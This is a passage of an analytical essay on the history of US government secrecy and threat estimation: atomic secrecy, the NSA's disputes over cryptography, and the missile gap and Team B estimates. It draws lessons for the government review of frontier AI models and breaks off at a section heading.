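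This secrecy nearly led to a disaster. Feynman's *Los Alamos From Below* describes how Emilio Segrè, visiting from the laboratory that designed the bomb, saw Oak Ridge workers wheeling around large containers of uranium solution. The workers planned to handle enriched uranium the same way. Army officers knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needed and thought the plant was safe as long as it held less. Nobody had told them that water slows neutrons, which makes them much more likely to split uranium. A far smaller amount in solution can therefore start a chain reaction and kill people nearby with radiation.

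Richard Feynman, then in his twenties, went to inspect the plant at Oak Ridge and found large stacks of boxes on both sides of the same wall. On the advice of Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, he said that the laboratory could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the people there understood how the material behaved. The colonel in charge thought for a few minutes and agreed to let him explain. The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists Richard P Feynman* confirms that he worked briefly on nuclear safety at Oak Ridge, but the details come from his own account thirty years later, and he was famous for telling stories. His point is still sound, because it is hard to follow a rule about keeping boxes apart if you don't know that neutrons go through walls.

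Compartmentalisation did not keep the bomb secret from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, and David Greenglass, an Army machinist, also passed on information. All three were authorised to work there. Fuchs knew so much partly because Oppenheimer had insisted that scientists discuss their problems across groups, which probably also sped up the bomb's development. Historians usually estimate that the spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. The secrecy was more effective at keeping Americans uninformed, and Stalin knew about the bomb long before Harry Truman, who learned the details only after becoming president.

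### Information that is "born secret"

Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021), the fullest history of American nuclear secrecy, divides that history into three periods, starting with the Second World War, according to *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* in Physics Today. Rindzevičiūtė (2023), introducing a scholars' debate on the book in *H-Diplo|RJISSF Roundtable 15-11*, highlights his definition of secrecy as a "regime", a set of ideas, activities and organisations that people must maintain. The Wilson Center's summary of the book, also titled *Restricted Data*, stresses that scientific secrecy this complete was almost unprecedented and that people contested it from the beginning.

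Congress nearly chose a much more open policy on atomic information. Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, in December 1945, favoured the free exchange of basic science and allowed secrecy mainly for technical know-how. Early in 1946, news broke of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. By April, McMahon's committee had dropped the distinction between science and know-how and changed one section's title from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information".

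The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed that August, created a category of information called Restricted Data. It covers "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as the production of fissionable material and its use for power. Such information is secret from the moment it exists, unless officials release it, a rule lawyers call "born secret" or "born classified". The senators did not expect the rule to protect the country for long, since in their words "the book of nature is open to careful, painstaking readers the world over". The War Department had wanted strict controls all along, but the news about spies seems to have changed the bill more than the department's lobbying did.

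The Act did not specify whether it covered ideas that private people developed without government help. This mattered little until the 1960s, when companies began to work on gas centrifuges, a new way to enrich uranium. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that had taken over from the Army, drafted a rule to control what they discovered. A history that the House Committee on Government Operations printed with its report covers five years of this effort. A Justice Department lawyer doubted that Congress had meant to grant so much power, and the New York City Bar Association thought the rule was unconstitutional. The AEC privately showed early drafts to the nuclear industry's trade group, which worried mainly about commercial secrets reaching competitors, and revised the rule to address the group's criticisms.

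The Atomic Energy Commission shelved the rule in 1969 and returned to an older practice, in which companies accepted secrecy by signing contracts that involved no payment. Its lawyers had advised against this in 1967 because each company's obligations would depend on what it negotiated. "Control by a process of negotiation seems an inappropriate method of governing," they wrote. The objection applies equally to the testing agreements that AI companies signed in 2026.

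### Secrecy to avoid lawsuits

The AEC also used secrecy to protect itself. Before April 1947, doctors working for the bomb project injected plutonium into seventeen hospital patients to learn how the body absorbs and excretes it. They did not expect the patients to benefit, and no paperwork showed that the patients had agreed.

In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, a senior medical officer of the project, recommended releasing a report on two of the patients because it revealed nothing that the rules protected. Two months later an AEC declassification officer refused. The officer's reasons, quoted in the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *The AEC's Reaction*, were fear of "a devastating lawsuit" and of the publicity it would bring. In July 1947 the heads of biology and health at Argonne, a government laboratory, said that releasing the report would not harm the national interest,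 but the AEC still refused.

In April Colonel O. G. Haywood had turned this worry into general guidance. He wrote that documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits" should be classified secret, according to Deseret News' *Fear of suits bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994). Staff at first applied the guidance even to routine checks on plant workers. Another colonel then told them to limit it to deliberate experiments, according to an archival note published by the Department of Energy.

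The AEC did try to prevent further abuses. In the same month, its general manager ruled that experiments must offer the patient some hope of benefit and that two doctors must certify that the patient understood and was willing. But the agency also used the new standard to decide which old experiments to reveal, so those that violated it stayed secret. The public could not obtain the full plutonium report until 1971, although its data supported safety rules across the industry. In 1995, the presidential inquiry judged that the initial secrecy, and later failures to be honest about it, had probably done more damage than the radiation, according to AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995).

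This case fits the institutional-interest explanation better than any other in these archives. The agency's experts saw no security reason for secrecy, and the officials who insisted on it gave a non-security reason in memos that took 47 years to become public.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine in Wisconsin, tested the born-secret rule. Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a clearance, had worked out the main principle of the hydrogen bomb from public sources, interviews and guesswork. The government went to court, and on 26 March Judge Robert Warren temporarily banned Morland's article. He reasoned that wrongly banning it would damage press freedom, but wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war that would end all freedoms.

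The lawsuit suggested that Morland was roughly right, which readers could not otherwise have known. A researcher for the defence also found secret details of hydrogen bombs in a report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing much of the same information as the article. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article. A settlement a year later released about 95% of the sealed evidence, but the defendants paid their own legal costs of about $250,000. No appeal court ruled on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional, so it remains law.

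Nobody has shown that the article helped any country build a hydrogen bomb, though a government that used it would probably not have said so. The article left out the difficult engineering, and a hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off.

### The Data Encryption Standard

For a long time, the NSA had so few competitors in cryptography that it hardly needed laws to control the subject. This changed in the 1970s, when banks began to send money between computers. The National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, asked for a cipher that companies and civilian agencies could use, and adopted a design from IBM as the Data Encryption Standard. The sender and receiver share a secret key, a string of binary digits, or bits. An eavesdropper with no better method has to try the possible keys one by one, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys.

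Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), writing in Stanford's alumni magazine, used a declassified NSA history to show that the agency had tried to persuade IBM to shorten its encryption key from 64 bits to 48. The NSA and IBM settled on 56 bits, which gives about 72 quadrillion possible keys. Stanford researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman calculated that a government could build a machine for about $20 million that tested a trillion keys per second. It could try every 56-bit key in about 20 hours, compared with seven months for 64 bits and less than five minutes for 48. A 56-bit key would therefore stop an ordinary thief but perhaps not a rich government. Admiral Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director in 1977, has since said this was roughly the aim.

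He was less frank in 1979, when he called the claim that the NSA had weakened the standard "totally false". Corrigan-Gibbs points out that this was misleading. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* had already found in 1978 that the agency talked IBM into a shorter key but did not tamper with the design. The design was unusually good. An IBM designer disclosed in the 1990s that the company had strengthened the cipher against a powerful attack that academics discovered only around 1990, and had kept quiet about the attack after talking to the NSA. The agency's two missions seem to have produced a cipher that was hard to break by mathematical analysis but only moderately hard to break by brute force.

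### A warning letter and two secrecy orders

In 1976 Diffie and Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people who have never met agree on a secret key over an open line. The NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had not used any classified material, but still regarded the technique as classified.

In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, the engineers' society that had published cryptography research by Martin Hellman of Stanford, warning that the society and its authors might be breaking arms export laws. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that publication was legal and that the university would defend him, but that it could not go to jail for him. At a conference that October, Hellman presented his two graduate students' papers while they stood beside him on the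 stage. Nobody was prosecuted. The Senate Intelligence Committee later concluded that Meyer had acted on his own, which may be true, but the students could not have known that at the time. Hellman had previously asked NSA staff which topics to avoid, and they would not tell him.

The NSA also claimed powers over research funding that it did not have. In April 1977 two NSA officials told the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency that pays for basic research, that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over all work on cryptography. The NSF's lawyers had looked for such a rule two years earlier and found none. Fred Weingarten, an NSF official, agreed to let the NSA review proposals for technical quality, but would not accept secret reviews such as "Don't support this but I can't tell you why". Three weeks later one of the NSA officials thanked the NSF for agreeing to consider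 security as well, which it had not agreed to do. Weingarten wrote in a memo that the NSA seemed to want to "corner a bureaucratic expertise". The House Committee on Government Operations found that the NSA had exaggerated its authority, but did not try to establish whether this was agency policy or the work of individuals.

A defence agency can have the Patent Office issue a secrecy order, which forbids inventors to disclose their inventions. In April 1978 George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, received one for a cipher device, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order gave no reason and no end date. Three engineers in Seattle received another for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests, the government withdrew both orders within months.

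Inman blamed the Davida order on middle managers, who had not noticed that the material was already in print. He had approved the Seattle order himself, because his reviewers disagreed about it and he thought the agency should "err on the side of national security" in doubtful cases. Officials usually face no penalty for needless secrecy, but in this case they received bad publicity. Inman set up a board of senior staff to approve future orders, and the NSA cancelled 62 old ones in one year, partly because a new law required agencies to renew them. Of the seven that remained in 1980, six covered inventions from the 1930s.

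### Inman's case for restraint

In 1978 Inman gave the first press interview by an NSA director, and in January 1979 he made the agency's case in a speech. The NSA can read some foreign ciphers, but only as long as their users think they are safe. An American who publishes a new attack may alert those users to the weakness, and one who publishes a better cipher gives them a replacement. Either way the United States loses intelligence, perhaps permanently, and the public never hears about it.

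Publication might also reveal the principles behind American ciphers, a long-lasting risk because cipher machines stay in service for decades. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reported that the NSA still used equipment from soon after the Second World War and was designing new equipment to last until 2030.

Inman wanted to restrict a small core of information, under rules as clear as secrecy allowed, without stopping outside research, which he thought could benefit everyone. Under his proposal, the government would bear the burden of proof, a court would review its decisions, and anyone who lost money would promptly receive full compensation. He argued that existing laws left large gaps, because secrecy orders applied only to patent applicants and export rules did not restrict publication inside the country. He considered inaction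 a choice too, and told the House committee that the members of Congress who oversaw intelligence had seen documented cases in which publication had caused the country to lose vital information.

Inman's argument is serious, but outsiders could not check it. He also said that none of the ideas published so far were new to the government, and that his staff worried more about what the same researchers might achieve in ten years. The public therefore had to trust him about both past and future damage. Hellman thought Inman had left out the danger of poor commercial cryptography. In a letter to Stanford's lawyer, Hellman wrote that it was itself a threat to national security in a computerised economy.

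The NSA stood to lose its ability to read some foreign messages, which would have hurt the whole country. It also stood to lose its position as the only real expert in Washington, its influence over standards and grants, and its freedom from outside criticism, but these losses would have mattered mainly to the agency. Inman's case depends entirely on the foreign messages. The NSA's attempt to control the National Science Foundation's grants before it had any legal right to do so looks more like an effort to protect its own influence.

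### Voluntary review before publication

An internal NSA panel gave Inman three choices: do nothing, ask for a new law, or persuade researchers to cooperate. He sought a law similar to the Atomic Energy Act, but the agency's history describes his bill as "dead on arrival". Congress and President Carter wanted to reduce the Pentagon's control over trade and research.

In May 1978, the Justice Department concluded that using the arms export rules to stop scientists from publishing their own cryptographic ideas was unconstitutional. It thought a narrower system of review, with proper safeguards, might be lawful. The government did not publish this opinion. When a congressman asked about it in 1980, Inman replied that people hire lawyers to support positions they have already taken.

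That year the American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened the Public Cryptography Study Group to negotiate a compromise. The group's nine members came from scientific societies, universities and the NSA. By September they had not received the Justice Department's opinion, and they never sought security clearances. The NSA's general counsel suggested that they provisionally accept on faith that publication could harm national security, and they agreed.

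The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. It proposed voluntary prepublication review, in which researchers would send a paper to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency could ask for changes, cuts or a delay, and would explain its reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. The author could still ignore the result of the appeal.

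Davida, the only member to dissent, argued that nobody could separate basic research from practical ciphers, and that a voluntary system might lead to a compulsory one. Inman soon gave him some reason for that fear. In January 1982 he warned scientists to accept voluntary limits or face legal ones, on subjects including lasers and crop projections, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Ex CIA Official Forsees New Government Science Links* (1982).

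In practice the scheme was mild. By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, settling both cases with the authors. The agency still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, a law journal article, judged the scheme a failure and called for legislation. Inman recalled that it lasted about ten years and broke down as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

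The low number of objections may understate the NSA's influence, because the agency could also act through grants. In August 1980 the NSF told Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the RSA public-key cipher, that it would not fund parts of his proposal. The NSA wanted to fund them itself, and Adleman feared it would then classify his work. He got his NSF grant in December, on condition that he report any results that might need classifying and wait up to 60 days for a decision. The NSA's internal history expresses regret that the agency had approved an earlier grant that helped produce RSA. The proposal was so general that its reviewers "did not spot the threat".

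Decades later, Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the damage had been smaller than he feared, because for years few people abroad wanted strong ciphers. He also said he would now be more interested in getting good cryptography to companies quickly, and mentioned the theft of F-35 fighter design data. He had the benefit of hindsight, and the NSA has not published a list of the sources it lost.

### Basic research after 1985

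Similar disputes in other sciences led the Defense Department and the NSF to sponsor a study by the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy found in 1982 that the Soviet Union had acquired a lot of American technology, but little of it through universities and open research. President Reagan largely accepted this finding in a directive, NSDD-189, titled *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985).

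NSDD-189 covers federally funded "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Under the directive, those results should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the agency has to classify the research, and it should consider whether to do so before it awards the grant. In principle, officials can't fund open work and then press a researcher not to publish it.

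The directive ends with an exception for restrictions in "applicable U.S. Statutes", which would include export control laws. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, published soon afterwards in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called this exception a loophole. FAS noted that the Defense Department reaffirmed the policy in 2010. But the National Academies found that a newer label, "controlled unclassified information", had made the distinction between classified and unclassified material less clear by letting officials restrict material they had not classified.

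NSDD-189 gives little protection to frontier AI research, because most of it takes place in companies without federal grants, and the directive excludes proprietary work. When officials asked AI companies in 2026 to pause some encryption research, the directive did not require the officials to either classify the work or leave it unrestricted.

### Export controls in the 1990s

Export law treated strong encryption as a munition. In the early 1990s, American companies could easily sell software abroad only if its encryption keys were no longer than about 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 1.1 trillion possible values, and the machine Diffie and Hellman imagined in 1977 would have tried them all in about a second. In 1995, a French researcher used ordinary computers to break a 40-bit key from Netscape's web browser in eight days. Some companies also gave American customers the weak version to avoid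 maintaining two products.

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip as a compromise between strong encryption and government access to communications (ACM, 1994). Telephones would contain the chip, which used a strong cipher designed by the NSA, and the government would keep copies of the keys for use with legal authority. The scheme was voluntary, and hardly anyone adopted it.

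The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) recommended looser controls, because wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. Thirteen of the sixteen committee members had received secret briefings, and they concluded that the public could debate the policy properly without the classified details. The committee tested the NSA's position much better than the study group, which had taken it on faith, because people outside the agency had now seen some of its evidence.

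The US government moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's more lenient export control list at the end of 1996 and removed most of the remaining limits in January 2000. American companies had lobbied hard because foreign competitors were selling strong encryption, and some judges had ruled that the Constitution protects computer code as speech. These pressures explain the timing better than any change in the threat. In 2015, researchers showed that many websites still supported the weak keys allowed for export under the old rules, and that attackers could trick those sites into using them.

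### How far the history applies to AI

Ownership is one large difference between these cases and frontier AI. Groves controlled the factories, the staff and the results, while Hellman and his students wanted to publish. An AI company owns its models and often wants to keep its methods secret for commercial reasons, so it may welcome official secrecy that the Stanford researchers would have fought. It has more in common with the centrifuge companies, which mostly wanted the AEC to protect their trade secrets. But software companies fought export controls in the 1990s because the controls cost them sales, and an AI company that can't release a model has the same motive to resist.

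Secrets also last for very different lengths of time. British code-breakers secretly invented public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, and American academics reinvented it within about six years. The attack that IBM knew about stayed secret for some sixteen years, probably because few outsiders were looking for it. Thousands of well-paid people are looking for better ways to train AI models, and competitors have often matched one another's abilities within months. Officials who hide a general method should therefore expect a lead of only months. A specific software flaw may stay hidden longer, but attackers with similar models can search for it too.

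AI differs from the bomb most in how easily it can be copied. A country that stole Fuchs's description still had to build reactors and produce plutonium, whereas a thief who copies a model's weights needs only suitable computers to run it. The case for guarding weights is therefore stronger than the case for guarding most bomb designs, but much of the secrecy in these archives covered ideas. Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass were all authorized insiders, so protecting weights depends heavily on limiting what each insider can copy. This is different from limiting what engineers may know about a model's dangers. At Oak Ridge, keeping engineers from knowing the dangers of their work made the plant less safe.

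Prepublication review would be harder to transfer to AI. Wallerstein thought it worked for cryptography because the field had only a few dozen researchers, the NSA understood their work, and dangerous papers were rare. The NSA is also expert in hacking, but AI research is vastly larger than cryptography was and covers many subjects the agency knows little about. If AI produced 50,000 relevant papers a year and the NSA objected to them at the same rate as in 1982, it would have to read all 50,000 and settle more than 2,000 disputes.

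## Past threat estimates compared with what was later found

Historians can test whether an agency judged its rivals correctly by checking its forecasts. If an agency predicted how many missiles a rival would have in three years, they can compare the prediction with the actual number and see whether the error was in the direction that suited the agency. Officials' memos can reveal why they kept something secret, but not whether their judgments about rivals were correct.

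A single wrong estimate that suits the agency behind it is weak evidence of bias, because an honest analyst with poor information will also be wrong, often in the same direction. The evidence is stronger when several agencies with different interests reach different estimates from the same material. US agencies did so around 1960, and most of their estimates are now public.

### Bombers and missiles

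The first false alarm was about Soviet bombers. At a Moscow air show in 1955, Soviet pilots reportedly flew the same few Bison heavy bombers past foreign observers more than once. The next year, US analysts forecast as many as 800 Soviet heavy bombers by mid-1960, and Congress gave the US Air Force over $900 million more than the president had asked for. In mid-1960, the analysts estimated that there were 135, including tankers, according to the estimate printed in the U.S. State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*.

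Analysts did not become more sceptical about Soviet missiles when the expected bombers failed to appear. Howard Stoertz, a CIA estimator, recalled in a 1968 paper on the agency's mistakes that analysts presumed the Soviets had cut back on bombers in favour of missiles. The paper is filed with the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970).

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, followed in October. By December US analysts thought the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs ready sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. This forecast described what the Soviets could do, but newspapers and senators compared it with what the United States planned to build. The agencies did not start forecasting what the Soviets would probably do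 until early 1960.

The table gives their forecasts of Soviet ICBM launchers. The 1960 forecasts for mid-1961 come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the revised ones from the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The final row comes from *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history that was secret until 2011.

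| Estimator | For mid-1961, made in 1960 | For mid-1963, made in August 1960 | For mid-1963, made in September 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | 700 | about 250 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 | 75–125 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 | 75–125 |
| Actual number | 4 | 91 | 91 |

At first sight, the table strongly supports the institutional-interest explanation. The Air Force flew America's bombers and was building its ICBMs, so it could use evidence of a large Soviet force to argue for more of both. The Army competed with the Air Force for money. Parkinson and Potter count thirty-six dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate and conclude that these notes "supported the short-term interests of the individual services".

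Institutional interests explain the other agencies' estimates less well. The Navy was building Polaris missile submarines and could have justified them by pointing to a Soviet force able to destroy bomber bases, yet it gave a low number. The State Department's intelligence chief had no weapons programme to promote and put the Soviet programme between the CIA's figure and the Air Force's. The CIA had no missile programme to promote either, and its forecast for mid-1961 was more than thirty times too high. Even the Army and Navy were wrong by a factor of twelve. Interests may help explain why some agencies gave higher estimates than others, but not why all of them were so wrong.

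Most of the shared error came from limited reconnaissance. The U-2 spy plane had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and analysts concluded that missile bases could exist even though they had found none. Roland Inlow of the CIA calculated that a large programme would need up to 500,000 construction workers, but nobody could find signs of them. The Army argued in a footnote that this lack of signs was itself evidence, and that ignoring it led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

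Secrecy between agencies made the estimates worse. The Air Force kept its own closely held list of suspected launch sites and used it to brief the heads of the other agencies, but didn't give the data to the committee that assessed missiles. The committee's chairman, himself an Air Force colonel, had to formally request the briefing. When a working group reviewed about 95 suspected sites, it could confirm only the known test range.

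An advisory panel that included people from Hughes Aircraft and other defence companies pushed the estimates down, even though missile contractors also had an interest in a large Soviet threat. In August 1959 the panel noticed that the Soviets had carried out only 25 test launches, rather than the 30 to 40 it had expected, and concluded that this was not a crash programme.

Satellite photographs settled the question of the missile gap. The first usable ones arrived in August 1960, and by the following summer they had revealed ICBM bases under construction. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, also told his handlers that the gap was a hoax. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force had still insisted on about 50 in mid-1961, partly because the Soviet Union's "current aggressive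 foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability". Kaufmann later found the same circular reasoning in the case for invading Iraq.

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, deserves some of the blame because he boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Greg Thielmann, a former State Department officer, quotes him in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* as telling his son that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power. The alleged missile gap was also useful to John F. Kennedy in his 1960 presidential campaign. Thielmann thinks that the Air Force benefited as an institution from its high estimates but that its motives are hard to establish. The table doesn't justify a stronger conclusion.

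### Team B

By the mid-1970s, critics were complaining of the opposite error. The president's board of outside intelligence advisers thought that the CIA and the other agencies had underestimated Soviet weapons for years. In 1976 George Bush, then the CIA's director, let three outside teams examine the secret evidence. Two worked on technical questions. The third, the one people usually mean by "Team B", studied Soviet objectives under Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. Its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (CIA, 1976), states that the organisers chose members who took "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat.

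Team B expected the Soviets to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had fewer than half that number. Team B also considered whether the Soviet navy could detect American missile submarines by means other than sound. It had seen no such system in use but, like the Air Force in 1960, treated the lack of evidence as a sign of something hidden. It found the absence "difficult to understand" given how much the Soviets were spending, and suggested that some systems might already be in service. Soviet submarines did carry sensors for following another submarine's wake, but no evidence has emerged that they could find American missile submarines across the open ocean, which was the real danger.

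Team B's defenders have a good argument about earlier estimates. In separate views printed with the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), Senator Malcolm Wallop described a decade of official estimates. Analysts first judged that the Soviets would not try to match the number of American missiles, then that they would not go far beyond it, but the Soviets did both. Moynihan, who later led the commission on secrecy, also defended the team. He wrote that a similar experiment in 1962 might well have used people who had doubted the missile gap.

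The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits Team B with exposing "mirror-imaging", or assuming that a rival thinks as you do. This was a real weakness, but Team B's own reading of Soviet thinking was also unreliable. According to the History News Network, former Soviet officials later told interviewers that they had felt insecure even when they had more ICBMs than the United States. In 1983, the CIA concluded that growth in Soviet military spending had slowed from about 1976, the year Team B warned of a relentless build-up. Team B was right that earlier estimates had been too low, but it wrongly expected the same growth to continue.

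The Senate committee found that the choice of Team B's members had "predetermined" the outcome on Soviet objectives, though it thought some of the technical criticism was valid. Political appointees had commissioned the exercise over the objections of the previous CIA director, so it is better evidence of pressure from above than of an agency promoting itself. Some Team B members thought that civilian agencies had institutional interests of their own, and played down threats because of their rivalry with military agencies.

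### When the agencies saw too little

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. In July the CIA had judged that the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1950 and the most likely date was mid-1953. An American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the explosion on 3 September. On 20 September the CIA issued the same forecast again, apparently because its analysts had not been told about the dust. American officials had overestimated how long the Soviets would take to find uranium, and they did not yet know how much Klaus Fuchs had given away.

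Western governments underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme for much longer. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons, then secretly expanded its work on them until it employed tens of thousands of people. Anthrax from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979. US officials suspected the cause, but Western governments began to grasp the programme's size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Before then, US officials had also publicly accused the Soviets of supplying a toxin weapon called "yellow rain" in South-East Asia. That was probably a false alarm, as many scientists who studied the samples concluded that they were bee droppings.

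Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 was also larger than outsiders knew. American planners began the Gulf War with two nuclear sites on their target list, and inspectors later found about twenty. Iraq had been enriching uranium with electromagnets, a method Oak Ridge had used in the 1940s and few analysts expected anyone to revive. Many pre-war estimates put an Iraqi bomb five to ten years away, but some inspectors later thought it could have been one to three years away.

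These three cases refute the claim that agencies always exaggerate. They also count against a simple version of the institutional-interest explanation, since a larger threat would have justified larger budgets in each case. A narrower version still fits the Soviet biological weapons case. Few American officials had the tools to find that programme, because from above a laboratory making anthrax looks much like one making vaccines, and few had a weapon that finding it would help justify, because the United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969. This fits Bigo's idea that professionals notice the dangers their own tools can detect.

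Analysts also seem to overcorrect. After the missile gap, they underestimated Soviet missiles for a decade, and after missing much of Iraq's programme in 1991, they concluded in 2002 that Iraq had weapons it did not have. An official who fears blame will try hardest not to repeat the last embarrassing mistake. This self-protection can push estimates either way, unlike the earlier calculation, in which understating a threat was always worse for the official than overstating it.

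These cases are all famous because someone made a large mistake. Accurate estimates get less attention. In September 1961, for example, new evidence strongly supported the agencies' existing estimate that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles aimed at Europe. The same analysts were very wrong about another kind of missile. We therefore can't infer from a list of failures how often agencies fail, or whether they overestimate or underestimate threats more often. Overestimates can also take longer to discover, because disproving one may take years of searching for something that isn't there, whereas an unexpected nuclear test exposes an underestimate at once.

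A better method is to score every forecast, including routine ones. David Mandel and Alan Barnes did this in 2014 with 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts. The analysts were generally accurate and, if anything, underconfident. But most of the forecasts concerned political events abroad and did not affect which weapons Canada bought, so they are weak evidence of how accurate an agency's forecasts are when its budget is at stake.

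### Races against rivals who were not racing

In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl argue that mistaken estimates have led the United States into unnecessary races. Their examples are the missile gap and the atomic bomb. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb, but German leaders had decided in June 1942 not to make an all-out effort to build one. By racing, the United States brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner and gave Soviet spies something to steal.

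Secrecy is a small part of their argument, and they put more weight on fear and poor intelligence. They do point out that officials sidelined the Army's and Navy's doubts about the missile gap and kept the true state of Soviet forces secret for years. They also accept that the scientists, given how little they knew, were right to push for the bomb in 1942.

Soviet secrecy and Khrushchev's boasting did far more than American secrecy to create the belief in a missile gap. Until 1961 the US government didn't know the true number of Soviet missiles, so it could not have been hiding it. Belfield and Ruhl quote Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear planner, as saying that the 1961 estimate put the Soviet force at "exactly four" ICBMs, but the September estimate was 10 to 25 launchers, and the figure of four came from later analysis.

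The United States continued both its atomic bomb project and its missile build-up after learning that it had overestimated the threat. By late 1944 American investigators in Europe had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos for that reason, but almost everyone else carried on. The Kennedy administration knew by the autumn of 1961 that the missile gap did not exist, and went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs. A programme approved because of an exaggerated threat can then gain workers, contractors and new purposes.

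The rival may also have reasons of its own to arm. Trachtenberg (2020), in *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?*, cites the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who argued in the 1970s that the United States had not instigated the arms race with the Soviet Union. If Wohlstetter was right, a more accurate American estimate would have saved money but might not have changed what the Soviets built. Two selected examples cannot settle that dispute, but they make a good case for checking that a rival is racing before speeding up in response.

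### Judging an estimate of a rival's AI

Disagreement between agencies with different interests is one of the more useful things to look for. A reader in 1960 who knew only that the Air Force's estimate was the highest and the Army's and Navy's were the lowest would have had good reason to distrust the Air Force's. On AI, a useful comparison would be between the NSA's view of a foreign model and that of CAISI, which gains nothing from a larger budget for spying. This is harder when only one of them is allowed to publish. Agreement between agencies should count for less if they all rely on the same evidence, as they did when all their estimates for mid-1961 were wrong.

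It also helps if outsiders can check the estimate. Belfield and Ruhl cite the engineer Missy Cummings's warning that a country could easily fake progress in AI and lead others to chase abilities that don't exist. A staged demonstration could mislead people in this way, but anyone can download and test an open-weight model, which outsiders couldn't do with a Soviet missile. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) adds that frontier AI depends on huge, visible data centres and on chips from very few suppliers. Outsiders can therefore roughly estimate a country's computing power, but they can't see its unreleased models or count smuggled chips.

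An estimate can be checked only if it is specific. A forecast of "perhaps 500" bombers by early 1984 could be proved wrong, but almost no evidence could disprove a claim that a rival seeks superiority. According to the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Cold War estimates often mixed likely outcomes with worst cases. This makes their accuracy harder to judge.

Agencies have sometimes admitted their errors only in secret. In 1978 the Senate committee recommended that new estimates point out any findings that proved old ones false. The agencies had done this in September 1961, when they announced a "sharp downward revision" in the first sentence of a Top Secret document. The public learned of the change four days later because somebody told the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had himself promoted the missile gap. Stoertz's admission that the estimates had "grossly overestimated"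 Soviet prospects remained secret until 2005. With AI, even a correction made within a year may come after governments have acted on the mistake.

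## US orders and rules on the secret review of frontier models

The agency that tests a new AI model also supplies the government's estimate of how dangerous the model is. Joe Biden and Donald Trump chose different agencies for this role.

### The division of work in 2024

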